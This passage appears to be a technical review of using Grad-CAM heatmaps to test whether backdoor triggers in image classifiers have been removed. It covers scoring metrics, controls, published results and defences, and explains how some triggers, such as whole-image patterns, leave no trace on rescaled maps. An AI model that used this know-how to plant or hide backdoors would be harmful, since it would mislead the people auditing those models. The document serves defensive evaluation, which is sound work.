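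Both methods give the same map for Hoang's network, which has two dense layers after the pooling, so either will do. No proof guarantees that this map is faithful, so it needs more support from other tests.

### How many images

Hoang draws maps for 5 triggered test images after every epoch (one pass through the training data). That may be enough to watch progress, but it is too few to judge a repair. If the score has a standard deviation of 20 percentage points across images, the average over 5 images has a standard error of about 9 points. With 100 images, the number Lin and colleagues used, the standard error is 2 points.

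An average can also hide a backdoor that survives on only some images. If the map still highlights the corner on 5% of photographs, a random sample of 5 will include none of them 77% of the time, while a sample of 100 will include none less than 1% of the time. Reporting the spread and the images with the strongest corner activation, along with the mean, helps reveal these cases.

More images do not reduce the variation between training runs. Nwadike and colleagues trained their network four times from different random starting points. In *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality*, Cedro and Chlebus (2026) trained each model three times and drew maps for 200 images per run. Someone with a downloaded model has only one version of it, but can still repeat the intervention and train several control models.

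### What the grid can resolve

Image classifiers commonly use an image 224 pixels wide and a final map of 7 by 7 cells, so each cell covers 32 by 32 pixels. Suppose the trigger is a square of 20 by 20 pixels inside one cell, and the map is as good as possible, highlighting only that cell. A box around the cell has an area of 1,024 pixels, of which the trigger covers 400. A standard measure of how well two regions match is their *intersection over union*, the area they share divided by the area they cover together. Here it is 400/1,024, or 0.39, which is the highest score possible for a box made of whole cells.

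The limit depends on how the trigger fits the grid. If the trigger is a square in the bottom-right corner of the image and the box is made of whole cells, the best possible values are as follows.

| Trigger size in pixels | 7 by 7 map | 14 by 14 map |
|---|---|---|
| 20 by 20 | 0.39 | 0.64 |
| 40 by 40 | 0.64 | 0.69 |
| 60 by 60 | 0.88 | 0.88 |

Lin and colleagues used these trigger sizes in their single-target experiments, so the grid alone could explain part of the difference between their scores for small and large triggers. Corner placement also favours the smallest trigger. A 20-pixel square placed at random on the image fits inside a single cell of the 7 by 7 map only about a fifth of the time.

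Enlarging the map with bilinear interpolation removes the hard cell borders, but the width of the box then depends on the cut-off the tester chooses. One hot cell becomes a bump that fades to zero over 32 pixels on each side of its centre. Selvaraju and colleagues kept everything above 15% of the map's maximum when they drew boxes around objects. For a single hot cell away from the edge of the image, that cut-off gives a box about 54 pixels wide, and its intersection over union with a 20-pixel trigger is at most 0.14. A cut-off of 50% gives a 32-pixel box, and neither width measures the size of the trigger.

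The white square on CIFAR-10 fits unusually well because it fills exactly one cell of Hoang's 8 by 8 map. Moving it two pixels up and two to the left would make it straddle four cells, and the best possible intersection over union would drop from 1 to 0.25.

Interpolation also affects scores that add up heat. If all the heat on the original grid is in the corner cell, the trigger region contains all of it. Enlarging the map reduces that share to about 77%, because some heat spreads into the neighbouring blocks. For an interior cell, whose heat spreads in every direction, the figure is about 56%. The simplest remedy is to calculate the score on the original grid and enlarge the map only for display. The trigger region is then the set of cells that the trigger overlaps. A tester can also include other cells whose receptive fields include the trigger, as long as the comparison figures use the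 same cells.

### What scaling hides

The usual rescaling of each map to run from 0 to 1 can disguise what an intervention did. In the two-channel example, the cut in the trigger weight from 1.0 to 0.1 changes the raw "airplane" map like this:

$$\begin{pmatrix} 0.8 & 0.4 \\ 0.4 & 8 \end{pmatrix} \;\longrightarrow\; \begin{pmatrix} 0.8 & 0.4 \\ 0.4 & 0.8 \end{pmatrix}$$

After dividing each map by its own maximum, the same change looks like this:

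$$\begin{pmatrix} 0.1 & 0.05 \\ 0.05 & 1 \end{pmatrix} \;\longrightarrow\; \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.5 \\ 0.5 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

The trigger cell has lost nine tenths of its value but appears at full intensity in both pictures, so someone who looked only at that corner would conclude that the intervention did nothing. The animal in the upper left adds exactly as much to the "airplane" score as it did before, even though it has gone from barely visible to as bright as the colour scale allows. Its brightness therefore doesn't show that the model's attention has moved from the square to the animal.

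The tester should save the raw grid, with its negative values, before ReLU, rescaling and enlargement. Before-and-after pictures should share one colour scale with a fixed zero. Doubling every weight and bias in the final layer doubles the map without changing any predicted class, so the tester should print the class scores beside the maps to make such a change visible. For a network with global average pooling and one linear layer, the tester can also use the scores to check the code, because the mean of the CAM grid plus the bias must equal the class score.

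### Trigger share and the area baseline

The most direct score is the *trigger share*, the fraction of the map's positive heat that lies inside the trigger region $R$. Writing $M^+_{ij}$ for the value in a cell after replacing negatives with zero,

$$T = \frac{\sum_{(i,j)\in R} M^+_{ij}}{\sum_{i,j} M^+_{ij}}$$

This quantity has several names. *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* (2020) calls it Relevance Mass Accuracy. Pujol Vidal, Johansen and colleagues (2024), in *Verifying Machine Unlearning with Explainable AI*, call it Heatmap Coverage and average it over images. They wanted a model that counted people and vehicles in thermal images of a harbour front to stop counting people, and they used the boxes around the people as their regions. They made their heatmaps with SIDU, which needs no gradients, but the formula works for any heatmap.

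A trigger share is hard to interpret without knowing what share to expect by chance. A map with the same heat everywhere has a trigger share equal to the region's share of the area. This *area baseline* is 25% for the corner of the two-channel example, 1.6% for the white square on CIFAR-10, and 0.8% for a 20-pixel square on a 224-pixel image. The 33% left in the corner after the partial repair is therefore only slightly above chance on a grid of four cells, but 33% in one cell of Hoang's 8 by 8 grid would be 21 times the baseline. Pujol Vidal and colleagues report a coverage of about 0.4% for people in their original model, but we can't tell whether that is high without the area of the boxes.

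The baseline is easy to get wrong. Cedro and Chlebus score maps with Dual-Polarity Precision, which averages the share of positive heat that falls inside a region and the share of negative heat that falls outside it. Their Grad-CAM maps contain no negative heat, so the second share is zero and the score is half the first. They give 0 as the baseline for such maps and report that Grad-CAM did clearly better than that on photographs of pets. But the pets fill 29.7% of the image on average, so a uniform map would score about 0.15. Their two vision transformers scored 0.155 and 0.158, hardly better than a uniform map. The best convolutional network scored 0.225, which means that 45% of the heat fell on the animal.

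Small regions make the problem worse. In the same work, the marked areas of collapsed lung on chest radiographs covered 1.4% of the image, about as much as the white square covers on CIFAR-10. The Grad-CAM scores imply that between 1.4% and 2.0% of the heat fell there, which is close to the 1.4% baseline, even though the models could detect the condition fairly well.

The trigger share is a proportion, so it can also fall because heat has risen elsewhere. If the object channel's weight for "airplane" went up from 0.2 to 0.6 and the trigger weight stayed at 1.0, the trigger share would fall from 83% to 63%, even though the square would add as much to the score as before. Reporting both the share and the raw heat in the trigger region makes this visible.

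Second, the share is undefined when a map has no positive heat, which can easily happen on the target-class map once an intervention has worked. Cedro and Chlebus add a small constant to the denominator to keep the calculation stable. An empty map then scores zero, the same as a map with plenty of heat but none on the trigger. Reports should therefore give the number of empty or nearly empty maps separately.

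The positive share excludes negative heat, but the trigger appears as negative heat on the true class's map. The negative share is the fraction of all negative heat that lies in the trigger region. It is 100% on the example's "frog" map, because the only negative value is in the corner.

### Other scores

Hoang's Trigger Attention Ratio divides the heat in the trigger region by the heat in an object region $O$:

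$$\text{TAR} = \frac{\sum_{(i,j)\in R} M^+_{ij}}{\sum_{(i,j)\in O} M^+_{ij} + \epsilon}$$

The small constant $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero. Hoang reads a value above 1.5 as heavy focus on the trigger but does not say how to mark the object region, and CIFAR-10 has class labels but no object outlines. If the object region is everything outside the trigger and $\epsilon$ is negligible, the ratio equals $T/(1-T)$, so it carries the same information as the trigger share. A ratio of 1.5 then corresponds to a share of 60%. The area baseline for the white square is then 16/1,008, or 0.016, so a ratio well below 1 can still mean far more heat on the trigger than chance would give.

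The ratio of trigger heat to object heat is unstable when the object has little heat. With 8 units on the trigger, the ratio is 5 if the object has 1.6 units, 80 if it has 0.1 and 800 if it has 0.01. One such image can dominate an average. If four images have a ratio of 0.5 and a fifth has a ratio of 80, the mean is 16.4, which suggests that the model relies heavily on the trigger. The trigger shares for the same images are 33% for the first four and 99% for the fifth, with a mean of 46%. Using $\epsilon$ prevents an infinite ratio but makes the score depend on an arbitrary constant and on whether the tester rescaled the map first.

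Attention Shift, from Pujol Vidal and colleagues, compares the maps of two models. It subtracts the original model's map $H_o$ from the changed model's map $H_u$, takes the standard deviation of the difference over all locations, and averages over $N$ images:

$$\text{AS} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \text{std}\big(H_u^{(n)} - H_o^{(n)}\big)$$

Attention Shift doesn't show the direction of a change, because a standard deviation is the same for a set of numbers and for their negatives. A larger value is therefore not necessarily better, although it is treated that way. In the two-channel example, cutting the trigger weight lowers the corner by 7.2 and leaves the other cells alone, for an Attention Shift of 3.12. An attack that planted the trigger and raised the corner by 7.2 would also score 3.12, as would a change of 7.2 in the upper left that left the corner unchanged. Because Attention Shift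 measures how much the map changed, it might help to spot an intervention that did nothing. For a trigger check, the signed change in heat within the trigger region is more informative and no harder to compute.

Intersection over union requires a box, which can be drawn in many ways. Lin and colleagues run the Canny edge detector, a standard algorithm for finding sharp changes in brightness, on the heatmap and draw the smallest rectangle that contains all the edges. They acknowledge that a single rectangle cannot handle several triggers. It can also fail with one trigger. If the map highlights both the trigger in the corner and a patch on the frog, the rectangle covers both, and the score drops sharply even though the map has found the trigger. Partly for this reason, they add a second measure, which restores the original pixels inside the box and counts how much of the image still differs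 from the original.

The cut-off matters as much as the box. When Draelos and Carin compared heatmaps with object outlines, they tried cut-offs from 0.02 to 0.98 and kept the best one for each combination of method, class and model. That is fair for measuring how well a method could do. In a before-and-after check, it would allow the two models to be scored at different cut-offs, so the cut-off has to stay the same for both.

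Relevance Rank Accuracy, also from the CLEVR-XAI work, is a rank-based score that needs neither boxes nor cut-offs. For a region of K locations, it is the fraction of the map's K hottest locations that fall inside the region. The score ignores how hot those locations are. In the two-channel example, where the region has one cell, it stays at 100% as the trigger weight falls from 1.0 almost to 0.1, because the corner remains the hottest cell until it ties with the animal.

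The table gives the main scores for the "airplane" map in three versions of the example: the original model, the one with the smaller trigger weight, and the one with the larger object weight. The object region is the three cells outside the corner, and the box encloses every cell whose value is at least half the map's maximum.

| Score | Original | Trigger weight cut to 0.1 | Object weight raised to 0.6 |
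|---|---|---|---|
| Raw heat in the trigger cell | 8 | 0.8 | 8 |
| Trigger share | 83% | 33% | 63% |
| Trigger Attention Ratio | 5.0 | 0.5 | 1.7 |
| Attention Shift from the original | 0 | 3.12 | 0.57 |
| Intersection over union | 1.00 | 0.25 | 1.00 |

In the last column, the square affects the model's "airplane" score as much as before, yet the trigger share improves and the Trigger Attention Ratio improves by two thirds. The raw heat doesn't change, which is why every report should include it alongside the share. In the middle column, intersection over union falls to 0.25 because the box has grown to cover the whole image.

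### Controls

Models usually put more heat on the subject than on the background, and a conspicuous object may attract heat even if it is unrelated to the class. The area baseline doesn't account for this, because it assumes that a model that didn't rely on the trigger would spread its heat evenly. Two controls give a more realistic comparison.

The first is to put the same trigger on the same photographs and draw the target-class map for a control model. Adebayo and colleagues did this with hospital tags on radiographs. The four heatmap methods they tested tended to mark the tag even in models that did not rely on it. None of these methods belongs to the class activation family, so the effect may differ in size for Grad-CAM, but the result is a good reason to measure it. They also checked that their controls were clean by adding the signal to images and counting how many switched to the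 class being tested. They counted a model as normal if the rate was below 10% for every class and every signal, and as reliant if it was above 85% for one of them.

The control model should share the tested model's architecture, training data and training procedure, apart from the trigger. Training several control models gives a range of trigger shares. A repaired model's trigger share should fall within that range, which may be well above zero.

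The other control uses the same tested model but replaces the trigger with a neutral patch of the same size in the same place, such as a grey or striped square. If the neutral patch produces as much heat as the white square, the model may be responding to any object in the corner. The patch should contrast with its surroundings about as strongly as the trigger does, but it shouldn't look so much like the trigger that it sets off the backdoor. The tester can check this by measuring the attack success rate with the neutral patch.

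The two controls combine into one figure, with the trigger share $T$ averaged over the same photographs each time:

$$\big(T_{\text{tested}}^{\text{trigger}} - T_{\text{tested}}^{\text{neutral}}\big) - \big(T_{\text{control}}^{\text{trigger}} - T_{\text{control}}^{\text{neutral}}\big)$$

The first bracket is how much more heat the trigger gets than an arbitrary patch in the tested model. The second is the same difference in a network that never learned the white square as a trigger. If the four shares were 30%, 6%, 9% and 5%, the result would be (30 − 6) − (9 − 5) = 20 percentage points.

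A before-and-after check also requires testing the chosen map on the model before the intervention, to confirm that it can reveal the trigger. If that model has an attack success rate of 97% but the map has low values in the corner containing the trigger, the method or layer fails to detect the trigger, and low values there after the intervention are not evidence of a repair.

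## What the maps show in models known to have learned a trigger

Researchers can measure how often a map highlights a trigger by planting one themselves, because they then know which pixels caused the model's error. Sometimes the map misses the trigger. Lin and colleagues show a photograph of a harvester with a yellow square in the corner, which their backdoored model labels "tench", a kind of fish. One heatmap for that label highlights the hay instead of the square.

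### Thirty-six backdoored models

Lin and colleagues (2020) reported counts, whereas many later papers show pictures instead. They planted triggers in 36 models trained on ImageNet, using three architectures: VGG-16, ResNet-50 and AlexNet, an older and shallower network. Half of the models had one target class and a grey square as the trigger. The square was 20, 40 or 60 pixels wide and sat either in the bottom-right corner or at a random position. The other half had eight target classes, with a different trigger for each class.

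They tested seven explanation methods, including Grad-CAM, and drew a box around the hot area of each map. One score was the overlap between this box and the trigger, measured as intersection over union. Another was the *recovering rate*, how often the model returned to the true label after they pasted the original photograph's pixels back inside the box. The recovering rate is evidence about how the pixels in the box affect the output, because it comes from changing those pixels and running the model again.

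The table gives Grad-CAM's results for the single-target models, with the overlap first and the recovering rate second.

| Model | Position | 20 by 20 pixels | 40 by 40 pixels | 60 by 60 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | Corner | 0.26 / 0.63 | 0.17 / 0.13 | 0.22 / 0.24 |
| VGG-16 | Random | 0.23 / 0.51 | 0.42 / 0.58 | 0.23 / 0.22 |
| ResNet-50 | Corner | 0.16 / 1.00 | 0.59 / 1.00 | 0.74 / 0.92 |
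| ResNet-50 | Random | 0.17 / 0.97 | 0.63 / 0.91 | 0.40 / 0.47 |
| AlexNet | Corner | 0.35 / 0.49 | 0.40 / 0.63 | 0.18 / 0.57 |
| AlexNet | Random | 0.02 / 0.44 | 0.26 / 0.61 | 0.15 / 0.40 |

The average recovering rate is 0.88 for ResNet-50, 0.52 for AlexNet and 0.39 for VGG-16. Weak backdoors can't explain the gap, because the attack success rate was at least 91% in 17 of these 18 models and 82% in the other.

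Lin and colleagues conclude that only one of the seven methods, LIME, can reveal the entire trigger. LIME hides different parts of the image and fits a simple linear model to the resulting changes in the output. But this conclusion understates how well Grad-CAM did on ResNet-50, where its average recovering rate for the single-target models was slightly higher than LIME's 0.85. LIME's advantage comes from the other two architectures, where it averaged about 0.8.

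The ResNet-50 models classified only 68% to 77% of clean images correctly, so restoring a random photograph would often have restored a wrong answer. For the figures to reach 1.00, the test must have used only images that the model got right without the trigger, or treated the model's own answer on the clean photograph as the "true label". Anyone repeating the measurement needs to do one of these, since otherwise the model's clean accuracy limits the score.

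### The same overlap from opposite mistakes

For a 20-by-20-pixel trigger in the corner, ResNet-50 has an overlap of only 0.16 but a perfect recovering rate. This is possible because the box can contain the whole trigger and still be much too large. In that case, the overlap is the trigger's area divided by the box's area. The trigger covers 400 pixels, so an overlap of 0.16 corresponds to a box of 2,500 pixels, or 50 by 50. Pasting the original pixels into this box removes the entire trigger. The other 2,100 pixels in the box already matched the original, so the model receives the original photograph and gives its original answer.

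The map's grid alone may explain the size of the box. On a 7 by 7 map, the heat from a single corner cell extends about 48 pixels in each direction when the map is enlarged.

VGG-16 has almost the same overlap, 0.17, for a 40-pixel trigger in the corner, but a recovering rate of 0.13. Here the box is too small. If it lies entirely inside the trigger, which covers 1,600 pixels, an overlap of 0.17 corresponds to about 270 pixels, or roughly 16 by 16. Pasting the original pixels there leaves five sixths of the trigger in place, and the model usually still responds to it. These box sizes are rough estimates, since an average can mix good boxes with complete misses, but they match Lin and colleagues' observation that the highlighted region covered the whole trigger on ResNet-50 and a small area inside it on VGG-16 and AlexNet.

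The recovering rate doesn't penalise large boxes. A box around the whole image would score 1.00 on suitable photographs, whatever the map looked like. This makes AlexNet's result for small triggers at random positions hard to interpret. The overlap is 0.02, yet 44% of the images recovered. Some boxes may have been large enough to include the trigger by luck, or removing a sliver of the trigger may have been enough for the image to recover. Restoring a randomly placed box of the same size would show how much recovery to expect by chance.

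A low recovering rate is also ambiguous, because the label can fail to recover even when the heatmap locates the trigger correctly. In a case Lin and colleagues found on AlexNet, a box drawn from another kind of heatmap covered nearly all of a small trigger, but the few remaining pixels were enough to produce the wrong label.

This raises a problem with using the trigger's outline as the correct answer. In *Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attribution Methods*, Yang, Akhtar and colleagues (2024) object that the benchmark by Lin and colleagues doesn't guarantee that the trigger alone causes the change in prediction. Even when it does, the network may have learned to respond only to the square's upper edge. A faithful map would then highlight only that edge and fail the overlap test. In their own benchmark, Yang and colleagues also restore pixels from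 the clean image, but they use the heatmap to select the pixels instead of drawing a rectangle.

A trigger check requires less of a map than either benchmark does. The map doesn't have to cover the trigger, as long as the trigger region is clearly hotter than it would be in a control model. A small hot spot inside a 40-pixel square is enough, so some of VGG-16's poor scores may come from maps that would work well in a before-and-after comparison. Others may come from maps that would be useless for it, like the one of the harvester, and the averages don't distinguish between the two kinds.

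### Why ResNet-50 might do better

Lin and colleagues describe the difference between the architectures but don't explain it. One hypothesis is that it comes from the final layers. ResNet-50 uses global average pooling, which makes Grad-CAM equivalent to the original class activation map. VGG-16 and AlexNet instead flatten their feature maps before three dense layers, which can treat the bottom-right corner differently from everywhere else. Grad-CAM loses that difference because it averages gradients over all positions.

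If this is right, VGG-16 and AlexNet should have lower recovering rates for corner triggers than for randomly placed ones, because the dense layers are less likely to single out one corner when the trigger can appear anywhere. VGG-16's average rate is lower for corner triggers (0.33) than for random ones (0.44), but AlexNet's is higher (0.56 against 0.48). With three models in each group, neither difference is strong evidence.

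Cell size is another possible explanation. VGG-16's last feature maps have 14 by 14 cells and ResNet-50's have 7 by 7, so a single hot cell makes a much larger box on ResNet-50 and is more likely to cover the trigger. The heat could therefore be in the right place on both maps. Drawing Grad-CAM and HiResCAM maps for the same VGG-16 model would help to decide between the two explanations, because the grid would be identical and only the averaging would differ.

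A tester who has to use VGG-16 might also try Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies the Grad-CAM map by a sharper map of gradients at individual pixels. On the single-target VGG-16 models, it raised the average recovering rate from 0.39 to about 0.7.

In the models with eight target classes, ResNet-50 again had the highest average recovering rate, at 0.91, compared with 0.74 for VGG-16 and 0.40 for AlexNet. The details are less reliable. Lin and colleagues give the size of these triggers as 20 by 20 pixels in the text and 60 by 60 in the appendix, which would change the expected overlap. Some figures also seem to come from very few images, which would make even a recovering rate of 1.00 weak evidence. For one VGG-16 model, the rates for all seven methods are multiples of a quarter, as they would be with four images, and for one ResNet-50 model they are all multiples of a seventh.

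### Comparisons by eye

Most other evidence consists of example maps. In a 2023 evaluation of trigger characteristics, Abad and colleagues trained more than 11,000 backdoored models but drew Grad-CAM maps for only one setting. They enlarged CIFAR-10 photographs to 128 pixels and put a black square about 10 pixels wide in the top-left corner of 2% of the training images. They compared maps from clean and backdoored versions of four architectures, for photographs with and without the square and for both the true class and the target class.

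When the square was present, the heat clearly moved to it in the backdoored ResNet and VGG models. GoogLeNet, another network with global average pooling, showed a weaker version of the same shift. The maps of the clean models hardly changed when the square was added, although clean models do not always ignore a conspicuous object. The VGG result counts against any strong version of the pooling hypothesis, since this network also passes flattened feature maps through dense layers. But the heat can shift visibly toward the trigger without covering it, so the result is compatible with the low scores that Lin and colleagues measured.

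These maps also show that a backdoor can be visible even when it isn't stored in the convolutional layers. Abad and colleagues started from networks already trained on ImageNet. In all but AlexNet, they retrained only the last dense layer and the batch-normalisation layers, which rescale the values passing through the network. Most of the filters had therefore never adapted to the trigger. They must already have responded to a black square, and the retraining mainly adjusted the last layer so that this response counted towards the target class.

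The backdoored AlexNet was the exception in this evaluation, with heat spread over the whole photograph even when the square was present. Abad and colleagues attribute this to how poorly the network learned the backdoor, and its attack success rate did stay low in most of their experiments. But they also write that they chose the setting for the maps to ensure a successful attack, and they print no success rate beside them. Without that rate, we can't tell whether the map missed a trigger the model relied on or correctly showed that the model hardly used it.

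The architecture alone doesn't seem to be the obstacle. In *Defending against Backdoor Attack on Deep Neural Networks*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2019) trained an AlexNet on German traffic signs with a small square as the trigger, and the attack succeeded 81.6% of the time. The target-class map for a sign with the square highlighted the square. Adding the square hardly changed the map for a clean AlexNet. In the last convolutional layer, the trigger raised the largest value more markedly than it raised measures that combine all the values, as one would expect if a small patch acts through a few very hot cells.

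Nwadike and colleagues, who studied chest radiographs, drew maps after 1, 4 and 12 epochs of training. On their one example radiograph, the heat moved towards the trigger at all three points, and the middle layer's advantage was most noticeable after 1 and 4 epochs. They link the weaker result after 12 epochs to overfitting. If they are right, the best layer for a check could depend on how long the model has trained. They acknowledge that they did not examine triggers lying over anatomy relevant to the diagnosis.

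*Beyond Small Patches* (2026) extends these maps to images with several triggers, using a ResNet-18 trained on traffic signs and a set of ten ImageNet classes. In clean images, the Grad-CAM maps are centred on the object. When there are one or more trigger patches, the heat either concentrates on them or scatters around them. A single box fits a scattered map poorly, but the trigger share still works if the trigger region includes every patch.

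The same work also shows the heat returning to the object after its defence removes the trigger from the image, so the heat depended on the trigger. The defence does not change the model, so the backdoor is still there and the next image with a trigger can activate it.

These examples show that Grad-CAM often highlights a patch trigger in a model with a working backdoor. They are weak evidence of how often it fails, because papers usually include only a few clear cases. Lin and colleagues' recovering rates suggest that failures are common enough to matter on some architectures. Their tables cover three convolutional networks designed between 2012 and 2015 and no vision transformers. Grad-CAM has many possible versions for vision transformers, which adds another source of failure. A tester therefore can't assume that a success rate from the literature applies to a different model.

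### A rough first guess

Defences have mostly used the maps to choose a region of the image, then tested that region by other means. SentiNet, from 2018, uses Grad-CAM to find the most influential region of an incoming image and cuts it out. According to *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025), it then pastes that region onto other images and checks whether they are misclassified too. A trigger should cause the same misclassification on almost any image, which a piece of a real object usually won't do. Guo and colleagues report that SentiNet finds triggers with high precision but triples the usual computing time per image.

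Februus, a later defence, omits the check. It removes the hot region from every image and uses a generative network to paint in a replacement. The result depends on the cut-off for what counts as hot, and a defender who doesn't know the trigger's size has no good way to choose that cut-off. *Evolutionary Trigger Detection and Lightweight Model Repair Based Backdoor Defense* (Zhou, Ye and colleagues, 2024) points out that a cut-off that is too high leaves part of the trigger behind and one that is too low removes much of the picture. The repainting is imperfect, so it also damages clean images.

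Their own method uses Grad-CAM only to save time. It keeps everything above 0.7 on a map scaled from 0 to 1, draws a rectangle around it and enlarges the rectangle. The exact cut-off isn't important, since the next step searches inside the rectangle for the trigger. The search starts with 40 random candidate patches and improves them over as many as 100 rounds, by combining and altering them and keeping the better ones. It gives a patch $u$ the score

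$$\text{fitness}(u) = 1000\,f(u) + 1000\,p(u) - \frac{s(u)^2}{S}$$

Here $f(u)$ is 1 if covering the patch with the image's average colour changes the prediction, and 0 otherwise. The second term, $p(u)$, is the fraction of ten clean images that switch to the suspect image's class when the patch is pasted onto them. The last term penalises larger patches, where $s(u)$ is the area of the patch and $S$ is the area of the image.

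One of their triggers was a round British flag, 40 pixels across, on face photographs 160 pixels wide. A patch that just encloses the flag has a size penalty of 1,600²/25,600 = 100, which equals the amount its score gains when one of the ten clean images switches. Doubling the patch's width and height raises the penalty to 1,600. A loose box like the ones from ResNet-50 would therefore score lower than a tight one, even though both contain the trigger.

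After the search, the method pastes the winning patch onto clean images again and classifies it as a trigger if the predicted class changes for most of them. Zhou, Ye and colleagues note that the search could run without Grad-CAM. The map narrows down the candidates, but the decision depends on $f$ and $p$, which are both measured by changing images and rerunning the model. The 2025 survey recommends this kind of defence as one layer among several, not as a guarantee.

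### Triggers with no region to score

The triggers so far have all been patches, but many attacks use a trigger that covers the whole image. Blended attacks mix a faint second picture into the photograph, WaNet warps the image slightly, and BppAttack reduces the number of colour levels. Of the 16 attacks that Wu and colleagues implemented for their benchmark, 11 have triggers that cover the whole image.

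The trigger share can't detect reliance on a trigger that covers the whole image. The trigger region $R$ is then the entire grid, so all of the positive heat lies inside it and the share is 100% whether or not the model has a backdoor. More generally, if the trigger covers a fraction $a$ of the grid, the share can be at most $1/a$ times its area baseline. That limit is 64 times for the white square on Hoang's 8 by 8 grid, 4 times for a patch that fills a quarter of the image, and 1 for a whole-image pattern. Overlap fails similarly, since it would only measure how far the heat spreads.

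Looking at the map doesn't help much either, as a change to the two-channel example shows. Suppose that the trigger is now a faint pattern over the whole photograph, and that the trigger channel holds 2 in every cell instead of 8 in the corner. Its mean is still 2, so the "airplane" score is still 2.4 and the frog is still misclassified. The map, however, changes to

$$M_{\text{airplane}} = \begin{pmatrix} 2.8 & 2.4 \\ 2.4 & 2 \end{pmatrix}$$

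The hottest cell is now the one on the frog. After the usual rescaling to the range 0 to 1, the values are 1, 0.5, 0.5 and 0, the same as for the frog photograph without the trigger. The trigger still supplies 83% of the score, but the finished map shows no trace of it. Real feature maps would be less even, but rescaling removes any part of the response that is the same everywhere.

Whether the gap matters in practice depends on the attack. In transfer-learning experiments by Abad and colleagues, whole-image triggers were less effective than a patch, with success rates of at most 59% for WaNet and 90% for another whole-image attack, compared with 99% for the patch. Zhou, Ye and colleagues argue that patches are the greater danger in the physical world, because changes in lighting, distance and camera angle can destroy a subtle pattern. An attacker who submits digital files doesn't face that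 obstacle. *Quiet Triggers, Loud Footprints* (Tajalli, Berendsen and colleagues, 2026) reports success rates of 98.5% for WaNet and 99.8% for BppAttack on a ResNet-18 after 5% of the CIFAR-10 training images were poisoned.

Tajalli and colleagues compared ten attacks by the traces each leaves in the image, in the network's internal features and in its weights. WaNet and BppAttack changed the images very little but could still leave clear traces inside the model. One of the measures, the TAC–UCLC Product, is used to find channels that respond strongly to the trigger and also strongly influence later layers. Like the other measures in the study, it is not a heatmap.

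That is close to a class activation map without the locations. For a network with global average pooling and one linear layer, a tester can do something similar by computing each channel's contribution to the target-class score, $w^c_k F^k$, on the same photograph with and without the trigger. The changes in these contributions add up to the change in the score, however widely the trigger is spread. In the modified example, adding the pattern raises the trigger channel's contribution from 0 to 2.0 and leaves the object channel's at 0.4, so the reliance on the trigger is easy to see in the list of channels but not in the heatmap.

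## Comparing maps before and after an intervention

Few researchers have changed a model to end its reliance on a pattern and then measured the effect on a heatmap. Two studies give enough numbers to check the result. Hoang made a CIFAR-10 model unlearn the white square trigger, and Pujol Vidal and colleagues made a harbour-camera model stop counting people. The harbour study has no planted trigger, but it has a control model, which makes its numbers much easier to interpret.

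### Unlearning the white square

Hoang took the backdoored network and continued training it to lower a loss with three parts:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\alpha_t\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{poison}} + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{clean}} + \beta\,\lVert\theta-\theta_0\rVert^2$$

$\theta$ denotes the network's current weights and $\theta_0$ its weights before unlearning. $\mathcal{L}_{\text{poison}}$ and $\mathcal{L}_{\text{clean}}$ are the usual training loss, cross-entropy, on poisoned and clean photographs. For one photograph, cross-entropy is $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gives to the photograph's label. Ordinary training lowers this loss, which makes the label more likely. The minus sign before the poisoned term makes training raise the loss on poisoned photographs instead, a technique called gradient ascent, so the model becomes less likely to label a frog with a white square "airplane".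 The clean term preserves accuracy on ordinary photographs, and the last term discourages the weights from moving far from $\theta_0$.

The constants were $\lambda = 1$ and $\beta = 0.0001$. The weight on the poisoned part rose in equal steps from 0.05 in the first epoch to a planned 0.20 in the fifteenth:

$$\alpha_t = 0.05 + 0.15\,\frac{t-1}{14}$$

Training stopped early, after 14 epochs, when $\alpha_t$ had reached about 0.19. Three recovery epochs followed, using only clean photographs and a penalty for moving away from the unlearned weights.

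The push against "airplane" also grows as the model becomes less sure of that class, even if $\alpha_t$ stays constant. The gradient of $\alpha_t \ln p$ with respect to the "airplane" score is $\alpha_t(1-p)$, which is $0.01\,\alpha_t$ when the model is 99% sure of "airplane" and $0.9\,\alpha_t$ when it is 10% sure. The push is therefore strongest once the backdoor has mostly stopped working. The poisoned part of the loss neither stops the push at the level of a clean model nor rewards the answer "frog", so the square could end up counting against "airplane" or shifting images to some other class.

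Hoang calls the last part Elastic Weight Consolidation, a method that protects each weight according to its importance for what the model already does. The formula above, however, protects every weight equally, and only slightly. If all 623,690 weights moved by 0.01, the penalty would be about 0.006.

Hoang monitored progress using five Grad-CAM maps from each epoch and the Trigger Attention Ratio (trigger heat over object heat). Hoang advises practitioners to stop and change the settings if the heat has not started to move by epochs 5 to 7. The maps do not enter the loss, so drawing them did not change the final network. The paper reports the ratio only for the start and the end and describes no failed run, so it does not test whether the maps would have given a useful early warning.

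| | Backdoored network | After unlearning |
|---|---|---|
| Attack success rate | 96.51% | 5.52% |
| Clean accuracy | 82.49% | 82.06% |
| Trigger Attention Ratio | 1.876 | 0.604 |

### How much heat stayed in the corner

The ratio fell by 67.8% to 0.604, which Hoang takes as confirmation that attention moved from the trigger to the object. But 0.604 is not low. It means that the trigger still had about 38% (0.604/1.604) of the heat in the two regions combined, even though the square covers only 1.6% of the image.

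The trigger's share of the heat in the whole map depends on the object region, which is unspecified. If that region is everything outside the square, the trigger's share is 38%, or 24 times the area baseline. If the object region holds only half of the heat outside the square, the share drops to 23%. For the square to have no more heat than expected from its area, the object region would have to hold less than 3% of the map's heat. That seems unlikely on CIFAR-10, where the object usually takes up much of the photograph.

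The 0.604 is also a mean over images, so a single extreme image may account for much of it. If four of five photographs had no heat on the square and the fifth had a ratio of 3.02, the mean ratio would be 0.604, but the mean trigger share would be only 15%.

Hoang also doesn't say which class the maps explain. If they explain "airplane" throughout, the leftover heat could be a large part of a very small total, so the square might hardly matter. The raw heat in the corner would show whether it still does. If the maps instead explain whichever class the model predicts, the before and after ratios mostly describe different classes and aren't comparable.

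Even with all of these details, the ratio would need a control model for comparison. With one, we could ask what fraction of the gap to the control the intervention closed:

$$\text{gap closed} = \frac{\text{before}-\text{after}}{\text{before}-\text{control}}$$

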